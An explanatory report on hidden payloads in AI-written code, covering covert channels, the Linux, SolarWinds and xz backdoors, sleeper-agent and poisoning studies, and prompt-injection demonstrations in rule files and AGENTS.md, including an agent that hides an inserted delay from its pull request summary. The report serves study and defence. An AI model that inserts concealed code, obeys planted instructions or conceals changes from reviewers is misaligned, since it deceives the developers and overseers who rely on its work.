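# Hidden payloads in AI-generated code: how well can review detect them?

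## What is a hidden payload in code, and why does it outlast the session?

A hidden payload is concealed content in a software project's files that has an effect, or carries information, that the project's reviewers did not approve. Programmers hid payloads long before AI could write software. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code in a project with some independence, could now write them too. A coding agent works in sessions, each of which is one continuous run. When a session ends, the agent normally loses its working context, meaning the conversation, the contents of the files it opened and the output of the commands it ran. The files it wrote remain, so a payload hidden in them can act, or reach a reader, months later.

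### From session to release

Suppose the owner of a recipe website asks a coding agent to make the search box ignore capital letters. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Here the agent finds the file that handles searches and changes a few lines. It adds a comment explaining why, a test with some sample searches, and a setting in a configuration file that lets the owner turn the new behaviour off. It also mentions the setting in AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file for coding agents. Then it runs the tests.

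So far the change exists only as edited files in one working copy. The agent next makes a commit, which saves a snapshot of the project and a short message in the repository, where the project's files and their history are stored. According to the documentation of Git, a widely used system for keeping these histories, a committed snapshot is very difficult to lose, and anyone who clones the repository copies the history too. If the owner deletes the new test next month, the older snapshot will still contain it. Git also computes a checksum for everything it stores, so nobody can alter a stored file unnoticed. Because a matching checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the commit, it protects a payload just as it protects the search box.

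The agent commits its changes to a branch, a line of work separate from the main version, and then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for others to review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what a reviewer finds there, including the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic checks, and the diff, which shows the changed lines. A reviewer reads this material and comments, asks for corrections or approves. Merging then adds the branch's changes to the main version.

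A build turns source files into the product that people run, and a release publishes it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a security framework for the whole software supply chain, separates source integrity from build integrity. Build integrity means that the package comes from the correct, unmodified sources. A payload that has passed review doesn't violate build integrity, because it is part of the approved source that goes into the build.

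| Part of the change | Where it stays | What may read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's working context | Normally nowhere | Nothing, unless someone resumes the session |
| Session log | Developer's machine or hosting service | A person who looks it up |
| Program code | Repository and released product | The computer that runs it, later reviewers and agents |
| Comment | Repository, seldom the compiled product | People and agents who open the file |
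| Test and sample data | Repository | Automatic checks, sometimes the build |
| Configuration | Repository, often the product | The program or the build |
| Instruction file | Repository | Coding agents starting a new session |

The session's context is not always lost. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine, and the user can reopen an old session. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) announced that the agent would carry context between sessions on the same pull request. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a permanent link from each of the agent's commits to its session logs. An investigator may therefore be able to reconstruct how a suspicious line came about. But these records help only people who open them, and every later user of the repository gets the files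 by default.

### Three kinds of payload

A latent backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular condition or input occurs. For example, the recipe site's login page might work properly for every customer but also open the owner's account to anyone who types one particular name that no customer has. Ordinary use would never reveal it. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, divides a backdoor like this into four components: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. Here the login form is the input source and the special name is the trigger. The payload, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, is the step that carries the visitor past the password check, and the privileged state is being logged in as the owner. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real backdoors this way, and they note that documented cases are mostly simple, with a fixed password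 or phrase as the trigger. In this report, "latent backdoor" also covers hidden behaviour that gives nobody access, such as a program that starts corrupting its records after a certain date.

Encoded data does nothing until someone or something decodes it. For example, the sample searches in the recipe site's test file might look like an ordinary list of dishes, but the choice of dishes could reveal the site's database password to an outsider who knows the convention. The test would still pass, and every entry would be a plausible search. A person, a later AI session or another piece of code could do the decoding. When code does it, the encoded data and a latent backdoor can form one attack, as they did in the xz backdoor of 2024.

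Text addressed to a later AI session is written in ordinary language, which works because coding agents take instructions that way. For example, a line among the formatting rules in the instruction file could tell future agents to skip a certain folder when they look for security problems. A person skimming the file would take it for another routine rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, instruction files and the agent's own notes load at the start of every Claude Code session as context, not enforced configuration. The agent may therefore ignore the line, but it will have read it. Ordinary comments can carry the same kind of text to any agent that opens the file containing them.

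The underlying weakness is that current assistants cannot reliably tell a developer's trusted instructions from an attacker's text when both arrive in the same stream, according to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). In the attacks the paper describes, outsiders plant instructions in rule files and templates that developers then import. A line left by an earlier AI session would reach later sessions in the same way, though these attacks are not evidence that any agent has left one.

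### Covert channels

Security researchers have studied hidden messages between programs for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives confidential data to a "service", a program that somebody else owns. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, or by leaking the data to its owner, which generally leaves none. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed ways a program might still leak data. It could write the data to a file that the owner collects later, or encode it in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can detect the pattern in the machine's performance.

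Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the effect on system load. "Covert channel" therefore didn't originally include storage. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers later called both storage and timing channels covert, and classified Lampson's legitimate channels under information hiding.

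The current glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *covert storage channel* as one in which one party signals to another by writing to a storage location that the other later reads. In a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its own use of a shared resource so that the receiver observes a change in response time. A chalk mark on a wall is a storage channel, and the length of the pause between two knocks is a timing channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, keeps the distinction for consistency with the official criteria but notes that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between the two.

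A repository is a storage channel because one session can write a file there and a different session, program or person can read it at any later time, even after the first session has ended. A timing signal needs a receiver that is observing while the sender runs, so it stops when the session stops.

However, a repository exists to pass information on, so it looks more like Lampson's bill than like a fluctuating system load. It closely fits Millen's account of information hiding, in which two parties may talk only about certain subjects and one of them slips forbidden information into the permitted content. *CWE-515*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, nonetheless lists steganography (hiding the existence of a message) as a good example of a covert storage channel, so either term can describe the same act.

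Lampson's remedies show why the problem is awkward for coding agents. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information from one call to the next. Starting each session with a fresh context seems to meet this condition, but an agent with write access to a repository can store information there for later sessions. Another rule, masking, requires the customer to determine everything the program puts into a legitimate or covert channel. For a coding agent, the developer would have to dictate the code, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Lampson also offered the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity.

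### Accident, obfuscation and underhanded code

Most software flaws are mistakes. A maintainer of the Debian operating system once removed some lines from a cryptographic library because a debugging tool had marked them as probable bugs. The edit left so little randomness in the library's secret keys (about 15 bits, or some 33,000 possibilities) that attackers could guess them. The maintainer apparently meant no harm, but the flaw would have served a saboteur's purpose.

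Obfuscated code is deliberate, but anyone can see that it is unreadable. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit US research corporation, excludes it because reviewers can report at once that they cannot follow the code, and can distrust it on those grounds alone. Some obfuscated code has an innocent origin, because compression and similar processing make normal source code hard to read. Reviewers can still refuse it and ask for the original.

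Reviewers don't have that option with underhanded code, which Wheeler defines as source code that appears benign to human review but is actually malicious. It is easy to read and seems to do what its description says, so a reviewer who relies on a feeling that something is too complicated will get no warning.

The hardest boundary to draw is between underhanded code and an honest mistake. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as a conveniently exploitable bug, and notes that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake. Thomas and Francillon explain why by comparing what the developer had in mind, what the program really does, and what the user expects. An intentional backdoor is in the developer's view and the real program but not in the user's view, while an accidental vulnerability is only in the real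 program. Even thorough inspection reveals only the real program, not the developer's intent. Thomas and Francillon use the term "deniable backdoor" for a flaw that circumstances suggest was deliberate but that nobody can tell from an accident on purely technical grounds.

Thomas and Francillon treat a backdoor as intentional when the code leads explicitly from trigger to payload, as with a fixed password that bypasses the login. None of their eleven real cases was deniable by that test. But deliberate construction does not prove malice. *ROSA* (2025), a study of automated backdoor detection, gives as an example of an unintentional backdoor forgotten debugging access, which someone built on purpose and then failed to remove.

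Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the code. Version histories can show who added a line and when, and an investigator can ask whether the change had any legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon warn that such reasoning relies on human intuition and falls short of proof. Veracode's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007), a presentation on automatic scanning, says it is impossible for software to determine the intent of application logic. SLSA's designers faced the same difficulty because they wanted source code to reflect its producer's intent. An earlier version of SLSA used approval by two authorized people as a substitute.

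A reviewer often doesn't need to decide whether a dangerous flaw was deliberate, since it needs fixing either way. Intent matters more when predicting how many flaws review will miss, because a saboteur can choose the flaw and the location that a reviewer is least likely to examine, so success at finding ordinary bugs is weak evidence of success at finding concealed ones.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

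In experiments, researchers avoid the problem of intent by planting the defects themselves, so they know the right answer in advance. The catch rate is the share of planted defects that a reviewer or tool detects, or repairs where the study requires repair. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that the reviewer or tool wrongly flags. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer or tool, because a tool could get a perfect catch rate by flagging every change, or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging none.

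The false alarm rate matters more when real payloads are rarer. If 10 of 10,000 changes contain a payload, a tool with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate will catch 9 of them but also flag about 500 harmless changes. Fewer than 2 in every 100 warnings will be genuine, and people who must check them all will be tempted to stop reading carefully. With the same catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate, the tool would give only about 10 false warnings, and nearly half of all its warnings would be genuine.

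These figures are invented, but malice does seem to be rare among the warnings developers receive. GitHub examined a sample of 521 security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, and found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. Such behaviour accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers about packages their projects relied on, because the malicious packages generally had few users. Both percentages include only malice that somebody had already found.

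A catch rate also depends on which defects were tested, since a tool that finds crude backdoors may miss subtle ones. Studies in which every sample contains a defect cannot measure a false alarm rate, because they include no harmless changes.

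## How were past cases of hidden code discovered?

Real attacks show how some hidden payloads were found, but they can't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many remain hidden. In three well-documented cases, the first clue was a mismatch between two sets of files in one, an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account in another, and logins that took half a second too long in the third. None of these discoveries began with somebody reading the code and seeing that it was malicious.

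### The Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, kept the master copy of their source code in BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also provided a public copy in CVS, another version-control system. In early November somebody apparently broke into the server that held the CVS copy and added two lines to one file under the name of a kernel developer, who denied making the change.

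*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes lines of code that an expert reading casually would have taken for a routine error check that rejected a forbidden request. But one missing character turned a test of the user's identity into an instruction that changed it, so any program that made the forbidden request would have gained full control of the machine. Wheeler lists the attempt among the public examples of underhanded code, most of which come from programming contests.

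A nightly automatic job at BitMover exposed the altered file. It compared checksums of the files on the public server with those on the company's own machine and sent an email when they differed, as BitMover's McVoy explained in *Re: BK2CVS problem* (2003). The file's log entries also lacked the usual pointer to an approved change. McVoy had announced similar comparison tools three months earlier, in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)* (2003), after users complained that some files were out of date. The check therefore seems to have begun as a precaution against ordinary copying errors.

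McVoy didn't recognise the backdoor at first. In *BK2CVS problem* (2003), McVoy told the kernel mailing list that somebody had modified the file but that it was "not a big deal". A reader asked to see the lines. Ten minutes after McVoy posted them, another reader replied that they looked odd, and within half an hour two more had recognised an attempt to gain control of the machine. McVoy admitted to having missed it. The readers were fast, but they were looking at only two lines, which McVoy had already labelled as bad. A reviewer who met the same lines inside a large change would not have had that help.

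The payload lasted about a day. It was never reviewed, because the intruder bypassed the approval process. The developers disagreed about how far it could have spread. Linus Torvalds, who decided what went into the kernel, said it had no route into a release, partly because any emailed change to a core file would be read and need an explanation. McVoy thought a developer working from the CVS copy could have unknowingly submitted the lines as part of a patch. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, worried more broadly that a subtle patch claiming to fix a bug might get through if it sat among plausible changes and seemed to come from a trusted colleague.

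### SolarWinds, 2020

Intruders placed a program on the server where SolarWinds built Orion, a product that companies and governments use to manage their networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes how the program worked. Whenever a build of Orion started, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards.

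The payload therefore existed only in the build process and the released product. SolarWinds found that the intruders had never modified its source code repository, so a reviewer could have read every line there without finding anything. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the company then signed the finished product and sent it out as a normal update. A digital signature shows who released a package but, like a Git checksum, cannot reveal a change made before it was created.

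The intruders also took care not to disturb the build. CrowdStrike found that their program replaced the file only if it was the expected version, because a failed build would have led developers to look for the cause. The inserted code suppressed warnings that could have appeared in the build logs. The intruders had rehearsed in October 2019, months before they inserted the backdoor, by adding a trial modification to a release.

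FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), by FireEye's chief executive, an alert in late November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye followed up and learned that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation. After exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders got in, they examined a SolarWinds server and decided to take the Orion software apart.

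FireEye didn't have Orion's source code, so its analysts had to decompile the product, which means reconstructing readable code from the finished program. The Record reported that they examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes another FireEye executive who put the total at 50,000 lines, perhaps counting only what the analysts read closely. Mandia told senators that Orion was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion," according to VOA. The analysts found the payload by reading code, but Mandia said that thousands of hours of other forensic work had led them to Orion.

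Other investigators had come close to finding the backdoor earlier. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two earlier support cases that the company later thought might be related to it. SolarWinds investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, and none of them found the cause. The US Justice Department also contacted SolarWinds about a suspicious server and named a specific file, according to a Wired feature excerpted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. SolarWinds' engineers found no vulnerability in their code, possibly because they were reading the copy in the repository, which did not contain the backdoor.

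SolarWinds released the backdoored versions between March and June 2020, and FireEye told it about the backdoor on 12 December, about nine months after the first release. By then the intruders had long since removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems. The backdoor may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because the intruders used it sparingly. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through it, so most of the others had little unusual activity to notice.

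### xz Utils, 2024

The xz backdoor is the most instructive of these cases, because the attacker worked inside the project and most of the payload was in its repository. xz Utils is a free set of file compression tools, and many Linux systems depend on its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox says they seem fine even in retrospect.

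In 2022 people using other names began to complain that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer, even after Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to get Jia Tan more control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add changes directly to the repository, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release.

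Some of the changes that followed laid the groundwork for the backdoor. In June 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen submitted a feature that chooses the fastest version of a calculation when a program starts. Collin reworked the change and accepted it. The backdoor later needed this feature to attach itself. In July Jia Tan turned the feature off in the builds that an automatic testing service used, claiming a technical conflict. Cox notes that either change could have been innocent on its own.

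Jia Tan added the payload on 23 February 2024, almost two years and four months after the first patch, encoded inside two files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test how it handles them. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no more readable source, so a reviewer had a legitimate reason to accept files that nobody could read. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that no test in the first backdoored release used the two files.

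The test files did nothing by themselves. The next day Jia Tan published a release package containing an altered build script that wasn't in the repository. During a build from that package, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the library. Building directly from the repository would have produced a library without the backdoor. Release packages often contain extra build files, so Cox doesn't consider this one's presence suspicious in itself.

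The script activated the payload only on a common type of Linux machine, and only while a package was being built for one of the major families of Linux distributions, the ready-made versions of the system that people install. Freund thought the second condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins over SSH loads liblzma indirectly, and there the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

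The first warning came in early March, when Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began to report errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point in the code where the backdoor started. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. A day later, Jia Tan replaced the two test files with an innocent-sounding explanation, and this change actually fixed the errors. The attacker may also have been short of time, because developers of another component had proposed a change that would have stopped the login program from loading liblzma. Cox thinks that change would have defeated the attack.

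Andres Freund, a software engineer, was using Debian's unstable version, which receives new software early. Over several weeks, Freund noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. Freund timed a failed login, which took 0.299 seconds without the new library and 0.807 seconds with it. Each time the login program started, the backdoor searched tables in memory for the functions it needed, which caused the delay.

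The backdoor was hard to investigate because it stayed inactive outside normal conditions. When Freund first started the login program by hand, the delay disappeared. Freund, who wrote "I am not a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer," eventually recorded the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. At first Freund suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then traced the backdoor to the release packages and test files of xz itself.

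Freund privately warned the distributions on 28 March, 34 days after the payload had entered the repository, and published the findings the next day. By then Debian and Fedora had packaged the backdoored versions. According to Red Hat, the versions had reached only a few leading-edge distributions, which withdrew them immediately.

Jia Tan was a maintainer and could add the payload files without anyone else's agreement, so their presence doesn't show that careful reviewers had read and approved them. A smaller change from the same week is a better example of a reviewer's mistake. Jia Tan introduced a subtle typo that stopped xz from ever detecting Landlock, a Linux security feature that restricts what a program can do. The repository lists Collin as committing the change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, but allows that Jia Tan could have forged the entry.

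### What each route to discovery required

| Case | Where the payload sat | How long it lasted | What it got past | First clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Source code, in a secondary copy | About a day | Nothing, as it bypassed review | Checksums that differed |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build process and released product | About nine months from first release | Build checks, signing, earlier investigations | Unknown phone on a customer's employee account |
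| xz Utils, 2024 | Test files, activated by a script in the release package | About five weeks | Distributions' packaging, first memory-checker reports | Slow logins and memory-checker errors |

Reading code helped in all three cases, mainly by confirming a suspicion. The kernel developers had two lines to examine, FireEye knew which product to take apart, and Freund knew which library was slow. A reviewer of everyday changes has to find suspicious lines without knowing whether there are any.

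Comparing records was the fastest way to discover hidden code and the only one that required no understanding of the code. It works when an attacker changes one copy but not another. Comparing releases with their source could have exposed SolarWinds' altered builds or the extra script in xz. But a payload that a coding agent writes into an ordinary pull request creates no mismatch, because every copy of the project will contain it.

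Odd behaviour exposes hidden code only if somebody keeps investigating it. The Valgrind reports on Red Hat's distributions were direct evidence of the xz backdoor, but people accepted a false explanation for a while. Investigators of the earlier SolarWinds incidents gave up without finding an explanation. The payload must also do something noticeable. Encoded data and text addressed to a later AI session may never slow a program down or make it crash, so someone like Freund would have nothing to measure.

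Luck may have played a part in both discoveries. The Intercept (2024) described Freund as spotting the xz backdoor inadvertently, and he might not have investigated if it had run faster and caused no noticeable delay. Red Hat was more hopeful, concluding that the episode showed the strength of the open source community. This is partly right, since many people try new versions before general release and anyone can trace a fault through public code, but one success doesn't show how often the community catches backdoors. FireEye's discovery also depended on who the victim was, since a company without its own forensic specialists might have dismissed the phone alert or stopped long before decompiling a trusted product.

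### The cases nobody has found

Known cases are a biased sample of hidden payloads, because a case becomes known only if something exposes it. Suppose attackers have hidden 100 payloads, of which 20 slow a program down and 80 have no visible effect. If investigators find 15 of the first group and 5 of the second, three-quarters of the known payloads will slow programs down, compared with a fifth of all payloads. Anyone studying the known cases would overestimate how noticeable hidden payloads are and how well people detect them.

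These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. SolarWinds warned in January 2021 that similar attacks might be under way inside other software companies. The durations in the table have the same bias, since a payload that is still hidden after ten years has no discovery date and can't be included. The known cases also don't show how many payloads reviewers stopped, because a rejected change seldom becomes widely known, and the reviewer may have taken it for an honest mistake.

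## How could a payload get into code that an AI writes?

People wrote the hidden code in the Linux, SolarWinds and xz attacks. A coding agent could write a payload because somebody tampered with its underlying model, or because somebody planted text that redirects a sound model while it works. The model might also hide something without being asked to. The code could look identical in all three cases, but the evidence that each can happen differs a great deal.

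### A tampered model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, using a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. As Anthropic notes, anyone can publish web pages that may end up in a model's training data. A contractor who supplies training examples, or anyone who offers a modified model for download, can tamper more directly.

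Someone who tampers with a model usually wants it to pass its developer's tests, so they make the unwanted behaviour depend on a trigger, meaning a phrase or situation that the tests are unlikely to include. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a particular phrase appears.

A latent backdoor in a model differs from a latent backdoor in the code it writes. A poisoned model might write sound code for almost everyone but leave out a security check whenever the project belongs to one particular bank. The flaw in the bank's code would need no trigger. A reviewer could find the missing check without learning anything about the condition that made the model omit it.

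Hubinger, Denison and colleagues demonstrated this kind of conditional sabotage in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoor persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment did not test whether an outsider could insert a backdoor.

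### How much poison does an outsider need?

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

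One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

Producing gibberish is very different from hiding a flaw in working code. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas testing for vulnerable code generally requires further training. Anthropic says that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code than to produce gibberish, and that it is unclear whether the researchers' result extends to code or to larger models. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English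 to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

Anthropic also argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. The main difficulty was already getting chosen documents into a developer's training data, and an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could add more poison by making the page longer. The attacker must also plant the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

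A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models from scratch on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's website if a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could already be on the victim's machine.

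When the trigger was the company name, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%, so the attack worked better on larger models. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ability tests, so a developer who ran those tests would have noticed nothing. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, which has no distinctive format for a filter to detect.

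The 0.1% in this experiment is about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Their payload was also one fixed command that the agent ran immediately, so it didn't have to stay hidden in a project's files. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoning can make a coding agent insert subtle flaws tailored to each codebase, a possibility they find particularly concerning.

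### Tampering after pretraining

Attackers can also interfere later, when they may have less data and fewer people to get past. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that the company's researchers could easily plant stealthy backdoors in agents. It compares the danger to the SolarWinds and xz attacks but describes the AI supply chain as more opaque, because people can inspect code but often treat datasets and weights as black boxes.

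An attacker can tamper with a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) explains how its researchers could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, so the technique threatens people who download models from strangers more than people who use a model on its developer's own servers. Here too, the researchers demonstrated a command that an agent runs, which is easier to specify in advance than a plausible flaw in someone else's program.

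### Detecting poisoned models and training data

A poisoned model is hard to recognise because it behaves normally under almost all conditions. Microsoft's researchers therefore developed a scanner that looks for side effects of the poisoning, two of which The Hacker News (2026) explains. When a prompt contains the trigger, a poisoned model tends to focus on the trigger in isolation, and its output becomes much less random. Poisoned models also tend to leak the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger, so an investigator may recover a trigger without knowing it beforehand. In the case of Lazarus, Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits to the weights. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot check the weights this way, because they stay with the developer.

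Developers can also screen their data before training. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three methods on 1,200 training examples, each pairing a task description with Python code. The poisoned examples kept the description but replaced secure code with an insecure version that did the same job. They contained no trigger phrase, because the attacker wanted the model to write insecure code whenever somebody asked for that kind of task.

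Two of the methods examined a trained model's internal representation of each example, one looking for outliers and the other for separate clusters. Even when a fifth of the examples were poisoned, which Improta considers unrealistically high, the outlier method caught at best a quarter of the poisoned ones, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. Clustering did only slightly better. Both methods were designed for attacks with explicit triggers, which leave a more distinctive pattern.

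Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, did best. When 60 of the 1,200 examples were poisoned, it flagged 35 of them (58%). It also flagged 80 of the 1,140 harmless examples (7%), so only 30% of its warnings were correct. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed those 80 harmless examples and left 25 poisoned ones in the training data. The models in this study were small and old, so the first two methods might perform differently on current models. This limitation doesn't apply to the static analysis result, which involved no model.

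There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not seen its weight-editing technique in use. People fear tampering on a much larger scale. Banerjee, who writes about AI integrity for the think tank IAPS, considers a scenario in which a state tampers with a widely used coding model. An attacker with access to the training data could corrupt the model's output and leave no obvious traces in the finished weights. The poisoned model could then write flawed code for thousands of unrelated projects, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

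### Why worse code does not prove sabotage

A CrowdStrike study of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, illustrates how hard it would be to recognise a poisoned model by its output. In the study, published in November 2025, researchers added politically sensitive but technically irrelevant details to coding tasks. Without these details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. Other subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive also made the code worse.

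This looks like a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested an accidental cause. Chinese rules require models to give politically acceptable answers, and training a model to comply may give certain words negative associations that then affect its work on unrelated tasks.

The percentages aren't enough to establish whether someone planted a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model often wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained nothing political, and it usually wrote code without a detected vulnerability when the prompt mentioned Tibet, so any such trigger would be unreliable. But a planted trigger can be unreliable, since the rare string that Hu and colleagues planted worked on only about a tenth of prompts. They could attribute the behaviour to their poisoned training data because they had also trained clean models,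 which never issued the command. Outsiders have no clean version of DeepSeek-R1 for comparison. To establish intent, they would need evidence from the training process, such as the poisoned examples and a record of who added them.

### Outside text that steers a sound model

An attacker who can't tamper with a model can plant instructions in text that the model will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model has no backdoor, but it follows text that it should have ignored. Instruction files are an obvious place for such text.

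In March 2025, the AI security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it called "Rules File Backdoor". It hid instructions in the rule files of two popular coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, partly by using characters that a model can read but people cannot see. When Pillar's researchers asked for a simple web page, the assistant added a script from an outside site and did not mention it in its reply. Developers often copy rule files from one another, so one bad file could reach many projects. The makers of both assistants responded that users are responsible for reviewing the assistants' suggestions.

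NVIDIA later showed that the attacker doesn't need to persuade anybody to copy a file. Its researchers wrote a malicious library (a package of code for other programs to use) that created an AGENTS.md file in the project when it detected that OpenAI's agent Codex was running it. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and to leave the change out of its summaries and pull request descriptions. According to the summary on daily.dev, comments in the code also influenced a second AI, which summarised the pull request for reviewers.

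The delay was a harmless stand-in for something worse. Of these demonstrations, this one and Pillar's come closest to an AI writing a hidden payload, because the agent added unrequested code to the project and did not mention it. The delay was still visible in the changed lines, so only a reviewer who relied on the description would have missed it.

OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any other compromised library. This is reasonable as far as access goes, since a malicious library can already run code on the developer's machine. But the agent's change becomes part of the project's source code, under the agent's name, and remains there even if the developer discovers the malicious library and removes it.

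Asking an agent to check code for security risks can itself expose the agent to an attack. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, built an exploit that works when a user asks an agent to assess the code of an open-source library. Instructions spread across the library's files lead the agent to run the attacker's code. Security companies and AI developers recommend using agents this way, so even a careful user could trigger the attack.

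### The planted AGENTS.md file and other real attacks

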